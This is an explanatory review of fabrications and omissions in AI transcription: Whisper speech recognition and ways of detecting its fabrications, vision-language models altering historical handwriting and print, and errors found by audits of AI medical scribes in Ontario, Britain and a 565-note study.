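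The simplest scores measure the text, and some of them compare the transcript with a correct one by counting wrong characters or estimating how far the meanings differ. The best of these comparison measures correctly ranked a pair of HALAS transcripts, one with a fabrication and one without, about 81% of the time. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds the wording, ranked them correctly at most 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Perplexity is a weak signal because the wording of fluent fabrications is not unexpected.

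Barański and colleagues then trained a classifier on seven text measures, and it reached an F1 of 55.4% on Whisper large-v3. A version trained only on the other six recognisers' transcripts did almost as well, at 53.4%, so the signs of fabrication seem similar across recognisers.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, raised the F1 to 62.8% with a larger set of measures. But the F1 fell to 37.7% when they removed every measure that needs a correct transcript. Someone who already has a correct transcript has little need for a detector, so the lower figure is closer to how well the method would work in practice.

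### Asking a language model

An LLM judge is a language model that compares the recogniser's output with the correct transcript to detect fabrications. Atwany and colleagues, who developed the version that Barański and colleagues tested, found that GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of transcripts, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%.

On HALAS, GPT-4o mini found 62.6% of the bad transcripts (recall), but only 30.1% of its flags were right (precision). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fewer transcripts, with a recall of 35.7% and a precision of 50.0%. Both had an F1 of about 41%.

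Jasiński and colleagues raised the F1 to 49.3% by switching to the newer Gemini 3 Flash, then to 56.2% by adding a list of phrases that Whisper often invents, and to 58.7% by adding ten worked examples. Without the correct transcript, the F1 fell to 32.8%. A stronger language model may well do better with a correct transcript, but without one, no judge that sees only the text can tell whether someone really said "thank you".

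### Reading the decoder's internal state

The third approach uses activations, the numbers that pass between the 32 layers of Whisper large-v3's decoder as it writes each token. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) recorded these numbers at the marker that ends the transcript and trained a linear probe, a classifier that adds them up with learned weights, to separate good transcripts from bad ones.

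The probe was right 93.4% of the time on audiobooks and 88.1% on Common Voice, another collection of read speech. This was an easier task than finding fabrications in ordinary transcripts, because Glazer and colleagues compared only the transcripts that had no errors with those that had the most. A transcript can also have many errors without containing any invented text.

Another experiment used probes trained to tell speech from other sounds, focusing on non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Probes on layers 10 to 28 made no mistakes. The decoder's internal state therefore differed clearly between speech and other sounds, even when Whisper wrote a sentence for both.

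Barański and colleagues applied the same method to HALAS. A probe on layer 21 had an F1 of 53.1%, and one that combined layers 2, 13 and 23 reached 56.1%. Neither needs a correct transcript. Jasiński and colleagues read the internal state at every token instead of only the last, and their classifier, which takes the order of the tokens into account, had an F1 of 62.1%. A classifier that used Whisper's own measures of confidence, repetition and silence reached only 23.6%.

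The table compares these detectors on the HALAS test clips, using transcripts from Whisper large-v3.

| Detector | Needs a correct transcript | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Seven text measures | Yes | 48.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Larger set of text measures | Yes | 54.4% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
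| Decoder state at the last token, one layer | No | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Decoder state at the last token, three layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| Decoder state at every token | No | 58.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Larger set of text measures plus decoder state at every token | Yes | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

Reading the decoder's state is the most useful of these methods when no correct transcript exists, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial transcription services don't provide. Single invented words are still hard to detect with any method. Text measures, an LLM judge and reading the decoder's state all missed the same 12% of fabrications, almost all of them one short word such as "was" or "the".

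### How many flags would be right

The best detector in *HALAS*, the three-layer probe, classifies 86.4% of the test transcripts correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those transcripts contain no fabrication.

The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 8.7% of good transcripts. For every 100 bad transcripts, it catches 58.5 and misses 41.5. At a precision of 53.9%, it also flags about 50 good ones, for a total of about 91.5 mistakes. An accuracy of 86.4% means 136 mistakes per 1,000 transcripts, so about 149 of every 1,000 must be bad and 851 good. The detector wrongly flags about 74 of those 851. Flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 85.1% on the same clips.

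Suppose 1% of 10,000 ordinary transcripts contain a fabrication, and the detector's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. It would catch about 58 of the 100 bad transcripts and wrongly flag about 865 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one flag in 16 would be right. The detector that reads every token would do slightly better, catching about 67 and wrongly flagging about 850.

This could still save a reviewer time. Listening to the 923 flagged clips would uncover 58 fabrications, compared with about nine in 923 clips chosen at random. But the 42 fabrications in the unflagged clips would stay in the transcripts with no warning.

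The assumption that the error rates stay the same may be wrong, because HALAS contains unusually difficult clips. On clearer audio, the detector might raise fewer false alarms or miss more fabrications. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows how much such rates can change. Its detectors measure attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when choosing the next token. A recogniser's attention usually moves forward through the audio when it transcribes correctly, but often returns to the start when it fabricates.

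The detectors were trained on parliamentary speeches and tested on both those and phone calls. For the recogniser Qwen2-Audio, automatic labelling marked about 21% of the phone transcripts as containing fabrications, but the detectors flagged 67–79%. The published figures imply that the Qwen2-Audio detector using all the attention measures had a false alarm rate of about 2% on parliamentary speeches and 71% on phone calls. Performance dropped much less on phone calls for detectors built for another recogniser, Voxtral.

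The Qwen2-Audio detectors still ranked phone transcripts about as well as parliamentary ones, so Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the threshold. Anyone using such a detector on a new kind of recording would therefore need to check some transcripts against the audio by hand and reset the threshold.

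## Reading handwriting and old print: models that alter what the page says

Historians and archivists increasingly transcribe scanned pages with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Like Whisper, these models have a language prior, which can lead them to replace a legible old spelling, rare name or unexpected number with a more common one.

### Visible and invisible mistakes

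Older optical character recognition (OCR) relied mainly on the shapes of letters, and its mistakes are often easy for a reader or a spellchecker to spot. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) gives "furr5" and "5everal" as typical examples.

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two newer systems on about 10,000 lines from old English books, after training both on similar pages. TrOCR, a model built for character recognition, got 3.9% of words wrong. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, got 2.5% wrong, but its mistakes were harder to notice. TrOCR turned "Celtæ" into "Celteze", while Qwen turned "Antient" into "Ancient", "imploy" into "employ" and "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced". Many of TrOCR's errors were also real words, so how noticeable the two models' mistakes are differs only by degree.

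In a more controlled test, reported in *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) scrambled letters in Greek and Arabic texts and made clear images of them. A faithful transcription would keep the scrambled spelling. Scrambling raised the median character error rate by 3 to 6 percentage points for two traditional recognisers and by 11 to 42 points for five vision-language models. The vision-language models may have been "repairing" the words, though Karamolegkou and colleagues note that these models may just read unfamiliar letter sequences poorly.

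### How a correction removes evidence

In an invented example, a historian wants to know which of two clerks kept an unsigned fur-trade ledger. One line reads "Paid Jno Todd for 12 Mooss skins and 3 packs of furrs", and only one of the clerks writes "Mooss" and "furrs" in his signed letters.

A model transcribes the line as "Paid Jno Todd for 12 Moose skins and 3 packs of furs". This keeps the meaning and is easier to read, but it removes the original spelling, which was evidence of who wrote the line. The historian would have checked the image if the transcript had contained obvious errors such as "M0oss" and "furr5".

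Both transcripts have two wrong words out of twelve, a word error rate of 17%. But Humphries and colleagues also used a "modified" error rate, which ignores capitals and punctuation and doesn't count a corrected misspelling as an error. On that measure, the modernised line scores 0% and the garbled one still scores 17%. The modified rate suits someone who wants a readable, searchable text, but it hides the change that matters to this historian.

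### Fifty pages of English handwriting

Humphries and colleagues tested three 2024 language models on 50 pages of letters, diaries, memoranda and legal documents. The pages date from 1761 to 1827 and contain 9,911 words in 33 hands. As far as the researchers knew, none of the pages had appeared online, so the models could not have memorised them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same pages through two versions of Transkribus, a specialised handwriting recogniser that many historians use.

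| System | Strict word error rate | Modified word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transkribus PyLaia (older) | 27.0% | 17.4% |
| Transkribus Titan (newer) | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.9% | 8.9% |

The language models had instructions to keep the original spelling and punctuation, but changes to capitals, punctuation and old spellings still made up about two fifths of their word errors, compared with about a third for Transkribus. The modified measure ignores all three kinds of change together, so these figures don't show how many were changes to spelling.

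### A thousand pages of Russian print

Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books printed from 1752 to 1801. The books use the Civil font, a simplified alphabet that Peter the Great introduced. Levchenko chose scans that nobody had transcribed or published.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 3.4% of characters and 4.7% of words wrong when it read whole pages. Its word error rate rose to 16.0% when it read one line at a time. The extra context of a whole page did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose character error rate was 7.3% on whole pages and 5.6% on single lines. On a 100-page sample, an older Transkribus model trained on similar Russian print got 26.9% of characters wrong.

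The models often made the text look older than it was, although the expected mistake was modernised spelling. GPT-4o inserted obsolete letters in 59% of files, including some from medieval manuscripts that were no longer used in this kind of print. Levchenko suggests that the models had learned to associate these letters with old Russian in general, without distinguishing between periods. A historian might mistake the inserted letters for evidence of a printer's habits.

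### A second, correcting pass

Humphries and colleagues then gave each model a page image with a draft transcript and asked for corrections. The strict word error rate fell to about 14% when Claude and Gemini corrected each other's drafts, but barely changed when a model corrected its own.

Drafts from Transkribus improved most. After Claude corrected them, the best strict word error rate was 9.0% and the best modified rate 3.5%. Humphries and colleagues think these drafts improved most because a model can detect a misreading of "furrs" more easily when it is "furr5" than when it is "furs", which is a real word. The two rates imply that about three fifths of the remaining word errors were changes to capitals, punctuation or old spellings.

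In Levchenko's tests, however, a model given the image and a draft did no better than when it read the page from scratch, and without the image it made the transcript worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that correction from text alone improved results for four of seven systems on Greek but worsened them for six of seven on Arabic.

The quality of the draft may explain much of the disagreement. Humphries later reported, in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, that the newest models introduce about as many errors as they fix when correcting drafts, because the drafts now contain so few errors. Correction can still help with a weaker draft. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reduced a specialised recogniser's word error rate on court rolls from 18% to 12%, although it made one case worse.

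### How well current models read

Humphries reported in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had a strict word error rate of only 4.4% on the same 50 English pages. The model invented no passages, but 61% of its errors replaced what was written with something more probable, and another 6% were wrong names and numbers.

Other documents are much harder. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest character error rate on handwriting of any model tested, at 28.5%. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, most of them in Chinese. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.9% overall on text, tables and formulas. People who read each document once, without help, scored 77.1%, though Gemini beat them on ordinary text.

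Zhang and colleagues also measured how many errors came from language priors. They attributed an error to priors if a separate language model assigned the wrong text a higher probability than the right text, or if the error was a pure addition. By this measure, priors caused 63–91% of the models' errors and 49% of the humans'. But most of that gap comes from tables and formulas. On ordinary text, the share was 67% for humans and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was lower for some models than for humans.

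People and models differ more clearly in what they do when they can't read something. One medical record gave the diagnoses as acute mesenteric lymphadenitis, acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. The human reader put question marks in place of the illegible characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the third diagnosis right but replaced the others with diverticulitis and colonic polyps. It also changed an instruction to continue oral medication into two named drugs, one with a dose, and changed the doctor's name to one with a much more common surname.

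### Numbers, names and missing passages

Models can also change things they are able to read. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) built false equations from real handwriting, such as 37 × 9 = 533, and asked models to transcribe them. Sometimes a model wrote the correct answer, 333, instead. To allow for ordinary misreading, the researchers used the digits each model usually confuses to estimate how often it would produce a correct equation by accident.

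GPT-6 Luna corrected the arithmetic in 31 of 900 readings, compared with 4 expected from chance misreadings. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 corrections, compared with 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, compared with 2.9 expected, which is too few to rule out chance. Ten open models together made 431 corrections. In 218 of these, the model had read the digit correctly every time when the operator and equals sign were missing, so an inability to read the digit was not the cause. If a teacher marked homework from such a transcript, a wrong answer would get full marks, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change.

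An instruction to copy the equation exactly, even if it was wrong, lowered the correction rates of all ten open models from 0.9–8.0% to 0.0–6.2%, but did not solve the problem. When the models were shown one symbol at a time, they could not do the sum, but they also lost useful context and transcribed far fewer true equations correctly.

Models can also get names wrong. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which researchers use to investigate human rights abuses. Some models added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear, or replaced one person or country with another. These errors barely affect the character error rate, but they could make it appear that a police file named someone it didn't.

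Models also left out passages at the beginning, middle or end of a page. The best model's median character error rate was 1.7%, but its mean was 11.2% because a few pages had very high error rates. One reader of Humphries's report on Gemini 3 likewise complained that the model could skip whole lines.

### Comparing independent readings

One check is to have several models read the same page and compare the results. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes accepting a reading when two different models agree and sending disagreements to people. As with speech recognisers, this works only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

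Humphries tested a similar check on the 50 English pages. Gemini 3 Pro's transcript contained 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Comparing it with transcripts from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 produced 374 differences, including 106 of the errors. A person could therefore find 76% of the errors by checking about 4% of the words. Correcting those errors reduced the word error rate, again without capitals and punctuation, from 1.33% to 0.33%.

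All three models made the same mistake in the other 33 cases, far more than chance would produce. Even if Flash and Opus had each misread 5% of words at random, both would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 139 on average.

About a third of the shared errors were modernised or corrected spellings, including "Moose" for "Mooss". Three were wrong dates or numbers, and five were missing text. Comparing models therefore catches many errors but can miss the kind of change in the ledger example. Adding a fourth model would have caught 15 more errors but roughly doubled the number of words to check.

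### Line counts, doubtful words and samples

Counting lines is a simple way to look for omissions. If a page has 30 lines and the transcript has 29, the model has probably skipped or merged one. Lines are easy to count when transcribing whole pages with Levchenko's instructions, which have the model return each line as a separate item. Levchenko did not test line counting, but found that some models made more errors on pages with more lines, so those pages deserve more attention.

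Karamolegkou and colleagues tested a related check that withheld transcripts based on their length. It did not improve any system's median error rate, but the median is a poor test of such a check. Runaway repetition affected at most 1.5% of any model's output, and removing so few transcripts hardly changes the median. Neither method can detect a changed spelling or name.

Asking the model to mark what it can't read is another option, but an unreliable one. Gardella and colleagues told models to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text and not to invent anything. Shown an area with no readable text, most wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different words. Doubts marked by human transcribers are more informative. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares AI and manual transcription of a directory of doctors. All five AI workflows agreed less with the manual version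 on pages where the human transcribers had marked at least 5% of entries as uncertain.

An archive can also check a random sample against the images. FromThePage's *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) describes a tool on its transcription platform that compares an AI draft with a human transcript and calculates the differences. For a new collection, Levchenko recommends testing the model on 10 to 20 pages and separately scoring the period-specific characters it dropped or wrongly inserted.

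A reviewer can estimate how common errors are by checking a sample, but won't find most of them. If the reviewer checks 300 random lines and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%. In a collection the size of Levchenko's (28,657 lines), that would mean nearly 290 faulty lines.

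## AI scribes in medicine: an Ontario audit and a count of 565 notes

An AI scribe uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the consultation, then a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note. Either step can lose or add content.

Suppose a patient says that penicillin gives her a rash. If the recogniser drops the sentence, the allergy never reaches the language model or the note. Even if the recogniser transcribes it correctly, the language model may leave it out, or write "no known allergies" because notes so often contain that phrase. A doctor who compared the note with the transcript would notice the language model's mistake. But if the recogniser made the mistake, the note would match the transcript, and only the recording would show what the patient had said.

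Omissions are harder to define in a note than in a transcript. A transcript should contain everything people said, but a useful note is much shorter and can leave out small talk, repetition and a wrong date that the patient later corrected. The reason for the visit determines whether the note should mention that the patient has no chest pain. A missing detail is an error only if someone reading the note later would need it, and doctors can disagree about that.

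Some information never reaches the language model because nobody says it aloud. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes a review of 27 articles, which found that scribes can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state. Their summaries also tend to favour clinical facts over the patient's account of being ill.

### The Ontario audit

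Ontario tested AI scribes in 2024, before approving 20 of them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked the notes the vendors sent back.

The evaluators' comments became public in May 2026, in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). All 20 approved products had made errors:

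- Nine fabricated content. Some notes referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, although neither subject came up in the recordings.
- Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six did so in both.

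The last two figures imply that details about mental health were missing from 23 of the 40 notes. But none of these counts measures how often the products fail in ordinary use. Every product processed the same two recordings, so a single indistinct drug name could explain all twelve wrong drugs. The vendors also produced their notes offline. They had to sign a statement that nobody had edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result.

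Accuracy hardly affected which products were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Because accuracy had no minimum score, a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed with 371 of the other 510 points. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, but rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

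Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, the radio station CJME reported. He also stressed that the errors came from product tests, not real consultations, and that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week, according to CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel. But the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that was feasible. It would show that a doctor had accepted the note, but not that the doctor had compared it with what the patient said.

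Another objection was that the tests were old. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that newer and better systems had appeared since, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He is right that the audit can't show how current versions perform, though he added that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. The auditor, Shelley Spence, had a hoarse voice when she saw her own doctor, and she asked the doctor to look over the scribe's transcript afterwards.

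### What patients and doctors in Britain have noticed

Patients in England have found errors that their doctors missed. In July, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), which draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from volunteers. One volunteer, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary of their own appointment. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

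The findings drew more attention at the end of August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several more cases. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating around the nerves, but the scribe dropped "null". Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third stated that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The first two errors are omissions and the third is a fabrication, but all three summaries could pass for normal.

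A sample of 44 volunteers can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because people with a complaint are more likely to come forward. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. Nearly 90% of those polled who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe. Many of those appointments may not have involved one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its work.

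Some doctors who use scribes also report frequent errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, included 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% said the same of errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes better than their standard ones. Doctors can only report the errors they notice, so the survey provides little evidence about silent failures.

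### A count of errors in 565 notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic count. It covers three commercial scribes as they were in June and August 2026, so the objection that the products are out of date doesn't apply. The products are identified only as A, B and C.

All four researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its commercial products in the study and had no outside funding, but Composo has an interest in the finding that scribes need careful evaluation.

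Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes. In 57 of them, British clinicians spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American consultations. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, and the others produced one each. Some notes were missing, which left 565.

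The count had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one known kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. Claude discarded the candidates it had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. When they disagreed, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, decided.

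Both reviewers upheld 423 candidates and rejected 4,663. They disagreed on another 812, of which GPT-5.4 upheld 195, for a total of 618 findings. Different searches sometimes found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The errors were in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%), and one note had 18 findings.

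Claude rejected 90.6% of the candidates, more than the 81.3% that GPT-5.5 rejected, even though Claude had proposed the candidates itself and so might have been lenient.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the mix of consultations and products. Of the notes from consultations in which the researchers planted details, 18.3% contained an upheld error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings, so the planted details did not inflate the figure. Scribe A supplied half the notes and had the lowest rate, 21.3%, against 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. If all three products counted equally, the average would be 34.7%.

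Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because Scribes B and C worked from audio while Scribe A worked from a written transcript. Scribe A had no speech to recognise, so all its errors must have arisen while it was writing the note. Perfect transcription would therefore not be enough to make a scribe reliable.

### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows six of the groups into which Fox and colleagues sorted the errors.

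| Error | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Diagnosis missing | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
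| Invented date | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Examination that never took place | 13 | 10 | A telephone call produced physical findings |
| Cancelled treatment recorded as given | 2 | 1 | A note listed a thumb splint that the doctor had decided against |

The scribes had no patient records, which in a clinic would often supply the name and sex. Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with an upheld error from 31.3% to 27.3%. The invented dates are also debatable as errors, because a scribe in a clinic has the current date and may reasonably convert "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding those as well lowers the share to 24.8%. The share for scribes connected to patient records could differ from these figures, since a record might not prevent all of these errors and might prevent others.

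In a more dangerous case, a doctor asked about allergies during a consultation about chest pain, but the patient's answer was inaudible. Scribe B wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin, which could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. If the scribe had left a blank or a question mark, the doctor would have known to ask again.

Scribes B and C also included physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description came from the conversation, so each detail might match the transcript, but the note presented the patient's account as the doctor's observation. Such errors occurred in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the 142 consultations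 were remote, so they give no rate.

Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. A doctor was still arranging a heart tracing with reception, but Scribe C's note said the tracing was done. In another consultation, the note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

The splint error came from one consultation, in which the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then said "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar mistake. Fox and colleagues could not fit this into the published categories of scribe error. The splint wasn't invented, because the doctor had mentioned it, but the notes left out the correction that followed. A check that only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the words and pass the note.

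### How the reviewer's instruction changes the count

The 31.3% rate also depends on how strict the reviewers were. To measure this, Fox and colleagues had Claude review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors. They changed only the instruction, keeping the same model, transcripts and settings.

Under the original instruction, Claude had to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or if the candidate was "at all defensible", for example because the scribe had made a justified inference or the error was clinically unimportant. Under the lenient instruction, Claude judged whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the patient's record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

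Claude upheld 121 of the 1,295 candidates (9.3%) with the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) with the lenient one. All 902 changed verdicts went from rejected to upheld.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
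| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction. A team that used only GPT-5.5 might have reported errors in half of all notes, and a team that used the lenient instruction might have reported errors in nearly all of them.

Much of the difference concerns errors that are real but easy to excuse. In some candidate errors, for example, a scribe had put a fact under the wrong heading. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of these as errors, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A careful doctor might want the fact moved, but a reviewer looking for a reason to reject the candidate can point out that the fact is in the note.

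Fox and colleagues argue that neither standard gives the true rate, because there is no independent answer key. However, two clinicians judged a sample without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. Sebastian Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors. Hannah Warren-Miell, who was not involved in the study, confirmed 12 of 12.

But the two clinicians also judged 13 candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them important, and considered every one a real error. The strict panel may therefore reject many real errors, or the clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags. The test can't rule out the second explanation, because the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they judged.

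Vendors have found similar effects in their own products. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who work at a company that sells clinical documentation software. The share of notes flagged for fabrication fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as fabrications. Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested, reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2%.

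### Why other audits find more omissions

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors that the panel upheld across all 565 notes. Earlier audits, in which people reviewed the notes, found far higher shares. Fox and colleagues compare their result with three of them:

- Biro and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.
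- Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products and put the share at 76.3%.
- Kernberg and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT-4 to write notes, not a commercial scribe, and put it at 86.3%.

Fox and colleagues discuss vendors' evaluations of their own products separately from these three audits.

Strict review is part of the explanation. The panel upheld 24.6% of candidates from the fabrication search but only 6.1% of those from the omission search. A reviewer can check whether a statement is fabricated by looking for support in the transcript. To uphold an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the note needed the missing fact. In a companion study, the same team found that LLM judges have a similar weakness with omissions.

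The panel also counted a fact as present wherever it appeared in the note. In another check of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared in a different section. A human auditor might still count an allergy as missing if it appeared in the treatment plan but not in the allergy list.

Strictness can't explain the whole gap. In the 115 notes that Claude reviewed twice, omissions made up 22–34% of upheld errors, depending on which of the four standards was applied. Even if the reviewers had upheld every candidate error in that sample, omissions would have made up only 31.1%. Most of the difference from the 54–86% in other audits must come from something else, such as how the researchers searched for errors or which products they tested. Only one of Claude's eleven targeted searches looked for omissions. In Biro's audit, the same reviewers found omission shares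 29 percentage points apart for the two scribes, so the product matters too.

Omissions can make up a high share of a scribe's errors even if it leaves out little. Suppose that in 100 notes, one scribe makes 10 omissions and 2 fabrications, and another makes 30 of each. Omissions are 83% of the first scribe's errors and 50% of the second's, although the second makes three times as many.

Counting the notes that contain an omission avoids this problem. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to evaluate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and the physicians reported accidental omissions in 18%. The equivalent figure from Fox and colleagues is 15.4%. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the physicians judged their own notes from memory of real consultations, while the panel applied an unusually strict standard to notes from simulated ones.

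Error rates per sentence look much lower than rates per note. In a study with ties to a vendor, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, who found fabrications in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if each note has 20 sentences and fabrications are spread randomly, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one.

### Scribes compared with clinicians

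The count of 565 notes has no human comparison, so it can't show whether an AI scribe's notes are worse than a doctor's. The few direct comparisons favour people, but none is conclusive.

Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the same five consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. The raters used a version of a common rating scale that proved unreliable in a 2017 study, where two people's scores for the same emergency department notes barely correlated.

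Palm and colleagues (2025), who all disclosed links to the vendor they evaluated, reported hallucinations in 31% of notes by the vendor's AI scribe and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The physicians' figure may include real mistakes, but the raters may also have counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations.

### Checks for doctors and buyers

Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors concentrate on the parts of a note where serious errors were most common. A doctor can check whether the allergies, medicines and doses match what the patient said, whether any recorded examination took place, and whether the note contains the diagnosis the doctor gave. The doctor can also check that the name and sex are right and that planned tests aren't recorded as already done. The study did not test how many errors doctors would catch this way.

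Regulators rely heavily on clinicians to check the notes. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check does not count as a medical device. NHS England requires organisations to get an error rate from the supplier and to keep auditing their notes, but it does not specify how to calculate the rate. A supplier could therefore choose a lenient standard. One vendor advertised that its scribe captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a fault only if it was major or critical.

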